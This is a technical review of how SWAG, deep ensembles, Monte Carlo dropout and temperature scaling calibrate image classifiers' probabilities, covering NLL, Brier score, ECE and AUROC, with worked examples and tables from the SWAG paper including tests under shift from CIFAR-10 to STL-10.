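# Calibration of SWAG, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling under dataset shift

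## The methods compared and the measures of calibration

SWAG, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling are four methods for making a neural network's probabilities better match how often the network is right. Temperature scaling corrects the outputs of one trained network with a single number. The other three average the outputs of several networks, or of several versions of the same network. All four appeared between 2016 and 2019, and researchers have compared them mostly on image classification, where the network assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The comparison matters most in practice when the pictures in use differ from the training pictures. A network's probabilities usually get worse under such a change, by an amount that varies a good deal among the four methods.

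### Confidence, shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with K classes first computes K unbounded numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and then turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that highest probability is the *confidence*. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right: out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, a calibrated network gets 80 right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

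$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No real network meets it exactly.

Guo and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The gap was about 5 percentage points for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and 16.5 for a ResNet of 110 layers, which was more accurate but far too confident. They argue that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence in answers that are already right, and that this extra confidence carries over to test images where it is not deserved. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the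 test loss got worse. They do not claim that depth or width causes the problem, though calibration error grew with both.

Calibration is easiest on test data from the same source as the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two harder cases. Under *dataset shift*, the inputs have changed but the true label is still one of the K classes, as when somebody blurs a photograph of a dog or rotates a handwritten digit. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs belong to none of the classes, as when a network trained on animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number. Accuracy and every measure of calibration still apply to shifted inputs because these have correct labels, and ideally confidence falls in step with accuracy. For OOD inputs, where none of the classes is correct, one can only check whether the network is less confident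 than it is on familiar inputs, which is the task of *OOD detection*.

The literature does not consistently distinguish "dataset shift" from "out-of-distribution". *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses "o.o.d." for photographs of the same animal species taken by cameras at new locations, which is dataset shift in the sense above. The plain single network is called "vanilla" in one paper, "SGD" (after stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure) in another, and "MAP" (maximum a posteriori) in papers with a Bayesian outlook.

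### Two proper scores

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. For n test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.11 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, and Ovadia and colleagues list this weight on extreme probabilities as the measure's drawback. Most classifiers minimise NLL in training, where it is called cross-entropy.

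The *Brier score* takes the squared distance between the whole list of probabilities and the ideal list, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2.$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2 for each prediction, so no single mistake can dominate the average. Some authors also divide it by the number of classes, K. Ovadia and colleagues print the formula with this division, which would cap the score at 0.2 for ten classes. But their table for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, gives a median of 0.425 for the single network, so the tabulated values must be the undivided sums.

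Both are *proper scoring rules*. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, define the term: the expected score is best when the stated distribution equals the true one, and only then. Two classes are enough to see why NLL qualifies. Suppose the first class is the true one with probability q and the network states p. The expected NLL is

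$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope in p is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at p = q. Any other statement, bolder or more timid, costs more on average. The same exercise with the Brier score gives a slope of $4(p - q)$ and the same answer.

A proper score is best in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but it does not measure calibration alone. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard decomposition of the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are, resolution measures how far individual predictions move from those base rates, and reliability measures calibration. A network can improve its Brier score or NLL by becoming more accurate while its calibration stays the same, so a lower NLL alone does not show that one method is better calibrated than another.

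### Expected calibration error and its sign

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) aims at calibration alone. Since hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, the usual recipe sorts them into M bins by confidence, compares the share of right answers with the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

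The absolute value throws away the direction of the error. Seligmann and colleagues drop it and obtain a *signed calibration error*:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The value is negative when the network is overconfident overall and positive when it is underconfident. Overconfidence is normally more dangerous, because a user who relies on a high confidence will not look for a second opinion. In the signed version, overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others. Seligmann and colleagues found that this seldom happened, because most of their models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions, but they still report both the signed and unsigned versions.

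ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of a trivial forecaster that ignores the input and always predicts the base rates. With two equally common classes, it assigns each a probability of 0.5, is right half the time, and has an ECE of zero. A classifier that is right in 95% of cases at a confidence of 0.97 has a worse ECE, 0.02, but a better NLL, 0.20 compared with 0.69 for the trivial forecaster. Reports of ECE should therefore also include NLL, the Brier score or at least accuracy.

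### Why values of ECE from different studies are not like for like

The formula for ECE does not specify how to choose the bins, and the studies choose them differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, and Seligmann and colleagues use ten. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SWAG, uses 20. Ovadia and colleagues describe bins with edges at the quantiles of the predicted probabilities, so that each bin holds about the same number of predictions.

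The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. For example, a model might make five predictions at confidence 0.85, all correct, and five at 0.95, four of them correct. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.15. With five bins, the groups share a bin whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the same effect in general terms, as opposite errors that a bin can conceal.

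Finer bins do not solve this problem, because each bin holds fewer predictions and chance alone can then produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 25 predictions at confidence 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated network, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.06, and because the measure uses absolute values, differences in either direction count as error. With 2,500 predictions, the typical difference is about 0.006. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that binned estimates of the squared error have such a bias, which becomes negligible for large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), the squared estimate converges to the right value only when the bins adapt to the data, which fixed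 bins of equal width do not.

ECE also depends on whether the bins are weighted by the number of predictions they contain. Maddox and colleagues describe their ECE as the gap within each bin, averaged "over all bins", and do not mention weights, though they refer to Guo and colleagues for details. If 9,900 predictions are in a bin with a gap of 0.01 and 100 are in a bin with a gap of 0.20, the weighted average is 0.012 and the plain average is 0.105. Their code may well weight the bins in the usual way, with only the description being imprecise. Either way, their values can safely be compared with each other, but comparing them with values from another paper is risky.

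Newer papers report several versions of the calibration error or avoid bins. *h-calibration* (2025) reports errors for equal-width bins, for equal-mass bins with and without a bias correction, and for a scheme that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a fitted function that predicts the true frequencies from the stated probabilities. For the absolute-value error, this function only has to identify whether the true frequency lies above or below the stated probability, and mistakes about that matter little where the network is nearly calibrated. The large 2019 and 2023 comparisons of the four methods predate these estimators and use ordinary bins. A difference in ECE of one percentage point may be meaningful between methods in the same study, but between studies it may be due to different binning.

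### AUROC for unfamiliar inputs

None of these measures works for OOD inputs, which have no true class. The usual measure there is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). It needs a score s that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs, commonly one minus the confidence, or the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half:

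$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{familiar}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.80 and 0.50, there are six ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input has the lower confidence in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

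AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A network with badly wrong confidences can still have a high AUROC if those confidences are generally higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and a well-calibrated network can have a low AUROC. In two-class problems, AUROC can also measure how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Ovadia and colleagues use it this way, in place of accuracy, for a dataset of advertising clicks in which only about a quarter of the examples are positive.

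### Ten predictions and one temperature

Suppose a two-class network makes ten predictions, all at confidence 0.9, and gets seven right. The gap is 0.9 minus 0.7, so the ECE is 0.20 and the signed error is −0.20. The NLL is

$$-(0.7\log 0.9 + 0.3\log 0.1) \approx 0.76,$$

of which the three mistakes contribute about nine tenths.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. Suppose a two-class network always reports a confidence of 0.9 but is right seven times in ten, so that the best constant confidence is 0.7. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, which is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, at a confidence of 0.9 and log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, at 0.7. Setting T to 2.20/0.85, about 2.6, therefore lowers the confidence to 0.7, the ECE to zero and the NLL to about 0.61. The predicted classes and the accuracy do not change.

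If the data then shift so that the network gets only five in ten right, but the logits stay as large as before, the temperature remains 2.6, since nobody has refitted it, and the confidence remains 0.7. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 again.

| Situation | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no scaling | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
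| Original data, T ≈ 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Shifted data, T ≈ 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Shifted data, no scaling | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.20 | 0.82 |

In the last row of this example, the scaled network is badly calibrated after the shift, but the unscaled one is twice as far off. A fixed correction can become inaccurate and still be better than none, at least while the network errs in the same direction on the original and the shifted data.

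### Temperature scaling

In the general case with K classes, the scaled confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \quad T > 0.$$

Temperature scaling starts with a trained network and a validation set of labelled examples not used to fit the weights. The network's logits for these examples are computed once, followed by a search for the T that gives the lowest NLL on them. Raising T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, towards 1/K for each of the K classes as T grows, while lowering it below 1 sharpens them. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class stays the same for every example. Guo and colleagues found the best T in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second on the hardware of the time.

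Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% on a 152-layer ResNet for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. More flexible corrections did no better. Fitting a separate scaling factor for each class produced nearly equal factors. Fitting a full matrix of adjustments raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%, because a matrix with thousands of entries overfits a validation set of 5,000 images. The miscalibration of these networks seems to have come mostly from logits that were too large by a common factor, which a single number can correct.

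The weak point of temperature scaling is its assumption, which Guo and colleagues state, that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. The temperature T depends on both the network and the validation set, and it contains no information about how the network's excess confidence might vary from one input to another.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique. At each training step it sets a random share of the units in a layer to zero, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. Ordinarily the user switches it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. The same input then goes through the network S times, each time with a fresh random mask $m_s$ that decides which units drop out, and the final prediction is the mean of the resulting probabilities:

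$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta, m_s),$$

where θ stands for the trained weights, which all the passes share. If the thinned-out networks agree, the average is about as confident as each of them. If they disagree, it is less so.

There are two explanations of why this should help. In the Bayesian one, the random masks approximate draws from the *posterior*, the distribution over weights given the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer to interpret the method as an ensemble of networks that share parameters. They argue that any sensible approximation of a posterior has to depend on the data, but users often set the dropout rate without looking at the data. A user can apply the method under either interpretation, but the second makes it clearer that the user is free to choose the rate and that this choice affects the results.

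Results labelled "dropout" can come from rather different setups. Maddox and colleagues put a dropout layer before every layer of weights, tried rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 on validation data, settled on 0.05 and averaged over 30 masks. On one of their three architectures, a 164-layer ResNet, none of the three rates gave a reasonable network. Ovadia and colleagues also tuned the rate, used 128 masks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and saw little gain in the Brier score beyond about five masks. They also tested a variant with dropout only before the last layer, which needs less computation because only that layer is rerun for each mask.

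### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the averaged output of several networks that somebody has trained separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set out the recipe in 2016. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss, which for classifiers usually means the ordinary cross-entropy. Draw M sets of random starting weights. Train each network to the end on the full training set, with the examples in a different random order, and without any contact between the networks, so that all M can run in parallel. Then average the probabilities:

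$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m).$$

The default is M = 5 networks. The original recipe optionally adds adversarial training, in which each network also learns from copies of the examples altered slightly to raise its loss. Ovadia and colleagues describe their ensembles simply as ten networks trained from random starts on the whole dataset.

Random starts and different orderings of the data are enough to make the members of a deep ensemble differ, because neural networks have many different good solutions and each training run leads to a new one. Every member can therefore train on all the data. Older ensemble methods such as bagging instead give each member a different resample of the training data. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse.

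The ensemble averages its members' probabilities after the softmax. If three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the ensemble gives it 0.70. Where the members agree, the ensemble keeps their confidence, so unlike temperature scaling it can lower confidence on some inputs without changing it on others. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the ensemble's NLL never exceeds the average NLL of its members.

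### SWAG

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, is meant to produce a similar variety of networks from one training run. It builds on *stochastic weight averaging* (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, until the weights settle at one point. SWA keeps the learning rate fairly high and constant towards the end, so the weights keep moving around a *basin*, a connected region of weight space where the loss is low. The SWA network uses the mean of the weights collected during this phase. SWAG records both this mean and how widely the weights vary.

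Maddox and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and collected the weights once per epoch after epoch 160. On ImageNet they took networks that others had already trained, ran ten more epochs at a constant learning rate and collected four times per epoch. Each time a new set of weights $\theta_i$ arrives, the algorithm updates two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. At the n-th collection each average already covers n sets of weights, counting the starting point, and the update is

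$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\bar\theta + \theta_i}{n+1}, \qquad \overline{\theta^2} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\overline{\theta^2} + \theta_i^2}{n+1},$$

where n is 1 at the first collection, 2 at the second, and so on. The final $\bar\theta$ is the SWA solution, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$. The two averages give a variance for every weight on its own, which forms the diagonal part of the covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr).$$

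A diagonal covariance treats the weights as if they varied independently. They do not, and a full covariance matrix is out of the question: for ten million weights it would have 10¹⁴ entries. SWAG keeps a small part of it. At each collection the algorithm also stores the deviation $D_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta_i$ of the new weights from the running mean at that moment, because the final mean is not available yet. It retains only the last K deviations, K = 20 in the main experiments, as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. (This K is a rank and has nothing to do with the number of classes.) They supply the low-rank part:

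$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\hat D \hat D^{\top}.$$

The distribution over weights is then a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$ and covariance $\tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})$. The sum is halved because both parts contain the variance of each weight.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1.0 and SWAG then collects the values 1.2 and 0.8. The running mean goes from 1.0 to 1.1 and back to 1.0. The mean of the squares ends at 1.027, so the diagonal variance is 0.027. The stored deviations from the running mean are 0.1 and −0.2, which with K = 2 give a low-rank variance of 0.05. Half the sum of the two variances is 0.038, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2.

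To make a prediction one draws new weights from the Gaussian. With $z_1$ a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight, and $z_2$ a vector of K more,

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2.$$

The first random term perturbs each weight independently. The second shifts all the weights together along directions in which they moved during training, and computing it takes only about K operations per weight.

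A further step is necessary for networks with *batch normalisation*, layers that rescale the signals inside the network using a mean and variance recorded from training data. Those records belong to the old weights. New weights produce different signals, so for every draw the user has to run training data through the network again and replace the records. Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data per draw on ImageNet. They found that leaving the step out made the NLL markedly worse. After the update the sampled network makes its prediction, and the final output is again an average of probabilities, over S = 30 draws in most of their experiments:

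$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \tilde\theta_s).$$

Maddox and colleagues regard the Gaussian as an approximate posterior, but acknowledge that the theory that would guarantee this rests on assumptions that deep networks violate. They also expect it to understate the variance in most directions, because training covers very few of the millions of directions available. SWAG has no temperature to fit, but its learning rate, covariance scale and number of draws all affect the results and can be tuned.

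SWAG draws all 30 networks from around a single solution, whereas each network in a deep ensemble is a different solution. *MultiSWAG*, which Wilson and Izmailov introduced in 2020, is an ensemble of SWAG models. It trains M networks from different random starts, fits a Gaussian around each, draws S networks from each Gaussian and averages all M × S predictions.

### What the methods cost

The four methods differ in how much training, test-time computation and storage they need, so it is hard to define a comparison with equal resources. A deep ensemble of five members takes five full training runs. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG train once, then need one pass through the network at test time for each mask or draw. Ovadia and colleagues count the computation for k dropout masks or k ensemble members as k times that of a single network, but the ensemble has to store k sets of weights and dropout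 only one.

SWAG needs the most storage of the single-run methods. It keeps the mean, the mean square and K deviations, which makes K + 2 vectors the size of the network, or 22 with K = 20. These vectors can be stored outside the graphics processor's memory. SWAG also needs a batch-normalisation update for each sampled network. A user who expects many queries could do this update once for a fixed set of 30 draws and store the resulting networks, but prediction would take six times as much computation as with a five-member ensemble.

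Holding out labelled examples for validation leaves fewer for training. Only temperature scaling needs validation data for calibration itself. The other methods use them, if at all, to choose settings such as the dropout rate or SWAG's learning rate.

| Method | Training runs | Passes per test input | Stored copies of the weights | Validation data needed to calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
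| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1, plus the number T | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, with dropout | S (30 in Maddox and colleagues, 128 on images in Ovadia and colleagues) | 1 | No, but useful for the dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble | M (5 by default) | M | M | No |
| SWAG | 1, with a final phase at a constant learning rate | S (usually 30), plus a batch-normalisation update per draw | K + 2 (22 with K = 20) | No, but useful for the learning rate |
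| MultiSWAG | M | M × S (150 with M = 5 and S = 30), plus the updates | M × (K + 2) (110 with M = 5 and K = 20) | No, as for SWAG |

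## What the authors of SWAG found

The 2019 paper that introduced SWAG was the first to compare it with the other three methods. Maddox and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: VGG-16, a plain convolutional network with 16 layers of weights; PreResNet-164, a residual network with 164 layers; and WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. On ImageNet they used DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152. SWAG had rank 20 and averaged 30 draws in all of these experiments.

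The SWAG paper's tables report temperature scaling and dropout in combination with SWA. These are harder baselines for SWAG to beat, because SWA alone already improves a network's probabilities. All of these methods start from averaged weights, so any advantage SWAG has must come from averaging over the Gaussian. Deep ensembles appear only in one smaller experiment on CIFAR-100.

### Negative log-likelihood on the original data

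| Data and network | Single network | SWA | SWAG | SWA with dropout | SWA with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.3285 | 0.2621 | 0.2016 | 0.2328 | 0.2481 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.1814 | 0.1450 | 0.1232 | 0.1270 | 0.1347 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.1294 | 0.1075 | 0.1122 | 0.1094 | 0.1064 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.7308 | 1.2780 | 0.9480 | 1.1872 | 1.0386 |
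| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.9465 | 0.7370 | 0.6595 | – | 0.6770 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.7958 | 0.6684 | 0.6078 | 0.6500 | 0.6134 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.9094 | 0.8655 | 0.8303 | – | 0.8359 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.8716 | 0.8682 | 0.8205 | – | 0.8226 |

SWAG had the lowest NLL of these five methods in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where plain SWA had a lower NLL than SWAG, and temperature scaling lowered it slightly further.

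Much of SWAG's improvement over the single network comes from SWA. In six of the eight cases, switching from the single network to SWA accounts for 52% to 73% of the drop in NLL, and adding the Gaussian accounts for the rest. For ResNet-152, SWA hardly changes the NLL, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian. The accuracies of SWA and SWAG never differ by more than half a percentage point, so adding the Gaussian improves the probabilities but leaves the predicted classes mostly unchanged.

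SWAG's margin over temperature-scaled SWA is 0.09 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, but for the bigger networks it is only 0.006 (WideResNet on CIFAR-100) and 0.002 (ResNet-152). On those networks, SWA with a temperature fitted on a validation set could therefore provide most of SWAG's benefit with one pass per input instead of 30.

SWAG fits a Gaussian to networks produced during training. A simpler method would be to average those networks' predictions directly. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, called the lack of this comparison "fairly glaring". Maddox and colleagues ran it for their reply, which NeurIPS also published. On VGG-16 the direct average was better than SWAG, with an NLL of 0.1881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8979 on CIFAR-100. SWAG was better on the two larger architectures, and by a wide margin on the WideResNet, where its NLL on CIFAR-100 was 0.6078 against 0.7655 for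 the direct average. On CIFAR-10 the direct average of the WideResNets, at 0.1855, was worse than the ordinary single network. The reviewer found the new results encouraging but still had no good intuition for when and why the Gaussian helps, which the experiment does not explain.

### Expected calibration error on the original data

| Data and network | Single network | SWA | SWAG | SWA with dropout | SWA with temperature scaling |
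|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.0483 | 0.0408 | 0.0158 | 0.0284 | 0.0366 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.0255 | 0.0203 | 0.0053 | 0.0162 | 0.0172 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0166 | 0.0087 | 0.0088 | 0.0094 | 0.0080 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.1870 | 0.1514 | 0.0395 | 0.1108 | 0.0291 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.1012 | 0.0700 | 0.0587 | – | 0.0175 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.0479 | 0.0684 | 0.0113 | 0.0574 | 0.0220 |
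| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.0545 | 0.0509 | 0.0204 | – | 0.0190 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.0478 | 0.0605 | 0.0279 | – | 0.0183 |

The ECE results are much less favourable to SWAG. It had a lower ECE than the ordinary single network in all eight cases, but temperature-scaled SWA had a lower ECE than SWAG in five of them, including both ImageNet networks. Three of those five differences are too small to matter. The gap is about 0.001 for DenseNet-161 and for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 the spread between runs is as large as the gap. Temperature-scaled SWA was clearly better in the other two (PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-152), and SWAG was clearly better in the remaining three of the eight cases.

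Maddox and colleagues fairly describe SWAG as "competitive with temperature scaling for ECE". Elsewhere in the paper they call its calibration "on par or better", but that is wrong for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, where SWAG's ECE is 0.0587 and temperature scaling's is 0.0175. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, says SWAG gives good calibration on familiar data from a single training run. The figures support this when SWAG is compared with an uncorrected network, but not when it is compared with one that has a fitted temperature.

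Temperature scaling may have had a slight advantage on ImageNet. Maddox and colleagues used 5,000 of the ImageNet test images for validation and did not state whether they removed these from the final test. Any advantage was probably negligible, because temperature scaling fits only one number and can hardly have overfitted 5,000 images.

With PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWAG had the lowest NLL but more than three times the ECE of temperature-scaled SWA, at nearly the same accuracy. A simpler version of SWAG that uses only the diagonal part of the covariance also had a lower ECE (0.0239) and a higher NLL (0.6837) than full SWAG. SWAG's confidence may have been wrong on average but better at separating right from wrong predictions, which proper scores such as NLL measure and ECE does not. The difference may also come from how the paper weighted the bins in its ECE, which is unclear. If the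 first explanation is right, fitting a temperature to SWAG's output should remove much of the calibration error, but the paper doesn't report results for that combination.

SWA raised the ECE in two cases, the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-152, although it lowered the NLL and raised the accuracy in both. Averaging the weights without SWAG's sampling or temperature scaling therefore does not reliably correct miscalibration.

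### Ensembles of three and five networks

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with conventional ensembles. The reviewer wrote that an ensemble takes several times as much training as SWAG, but that one with as many members as SWAG has draws needs no more computation at test time and should perform substantially better. The published paper contains a comparison for one architecture on one dataset, PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100.

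| Model | Training runs | Passes per input | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.9465 |
| SWA | 1 | 1 | 0.7370 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 3 | 3 | 0.6922 |
| One SWAG model | 1 | 30 | 0.6595 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Ensemble of three SWAG models | 3 | 90 | 0.6178 |

One SWAG model did better than an ensemble of three independently trained networks and slightly worse than an ensemble of five. This is a strong argument for SWAG if a user can train only once, but the results favour the ensemble of five if computation is limited at test time, because it has a lower NLL and needs far fewer passes. The ensemble's NLL was still falling between three and five members, and Maddox and colleagues did not try the 30 members that would have matched SWAG's passes. They write that deep ensembles often perform somewhat better than SWAG but require several times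 the training.

The ensemble members were ordinary networks, each with an NLL around 0.95, whereas SWAG starts from an SWA solution with an NLL of 0.74. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of SWA and the Gaussian. An ensemble of SWA networks would have separated the two effects. Wilson and Izmailov later tested such ensembles in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They found that on corrupted images, ensembles of SWA networks usually had a lower NLL than ensembles of ordinary networks when the ensemble was small or the corruption severe.

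Maddox and colleagues also conclude that SWAG is "much better calibrated" than the ensemble of three. Their evidence is that the ensemble was more accurate than SWAG (82.1% against 79.9%) but had a higher NLL. The ensemble's probabilities must therefore have been worse in some way, probably by being overconfident, since the single network had an ECE of 0.10. But the paper gives no ECE for the ensembles, so it compares their calibration with SWAG's only through NLL, and SWAG's own ECE was worst on this network.

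### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Maddox and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks under dataset shift by applying them to STL-10, a photograph dataset modelled on CIFAR-10 but with a different image distribution. They call this transfer learning, although they did not retrain the networks or refit the temperatures.

| Method | ECE, VGG-16 | ECE, PreResNet-164 | ECE, WideResNet | NLL, WideResNet | Accuracy, WideResNet |
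|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.2149 | 0.1758 | 0.1561 | 1.1308 | 76.75% |
| SWA | 0.2082 | 0.1739 | 0.1413 | 1.0047 | 77.50% |
| SWAG | 0.1463 | 0.1110 | 0.1017 | 0.8710 | 77.09% |
| SWA with dropout | 0.1803 | – | 0.1421 | 0.9914 | 76.91% |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.2089 | 0.1646 | 0.1371 | 0.9706 | 77.50% |

On STL-10, SWAG had the lowest ECE and NLL with all three architectures, and its ECE was 26% to 33% lower than that of temperature-scaled SWA. It was still far from calibrated. With the WideResNet, its ECE rose from 0.0088 on CIFAR-10 to 0.1017 on STL-10.

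Temperature scaling had little effect because there was little miscalibration to correct when the temperature was fitted. With the WideResNet, SWA already had an ECE of 0.0087 on CIFAR-10, and scaling barely changed the ECE or the NLL, which suggests a temperature close to 1. Such a temperature does not help when the images become harder. On VGG-16, the scaled network was no better on STL-10 than the unscaled one. Ovadia and colleagues also found in 2019 that the ECE of temperature-scaled networks rose significantly as the shift became stronger.

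SWAG's advantage on the WideResNet is more surprising, because SWAG had a worse NLL than plain SWA on CIFAR-10. Averaging over the draws may have made the network somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10 images, which would slightly worsen its NLL on that dataset but help on STL-10, where the other methods were far too confident. The unsigned ECE cannot confirm this, because it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. If this is the reason, a temperature higher than the validation data require might have achieved part of the same effect.

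### The missing class

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes. The tenth is monkey in STL-10 and frog in CIFAR-10. According to the dataset documentation by galilai-group, the STL-10 test set has 8,000 images, 800 for each class, so one test image in ten shows a monkey, for which the networks have no output. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but report accuracy on all ten classes.

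Computing the NLL for a photograph of a monkey requires treating one of the network's outputs as the true class, and frog is the only output not already matched to another class. The paper does not state how monkeys were scored, but presumably a monkey counted as correct only if the network classified it as a frog. In that case, hardly any method could exceed about 90% accuracy. If every monkey counted as an error, SWAG's 77.1% accuracy on the WideResNet corresponds to 85.7% on the nine shared classes.

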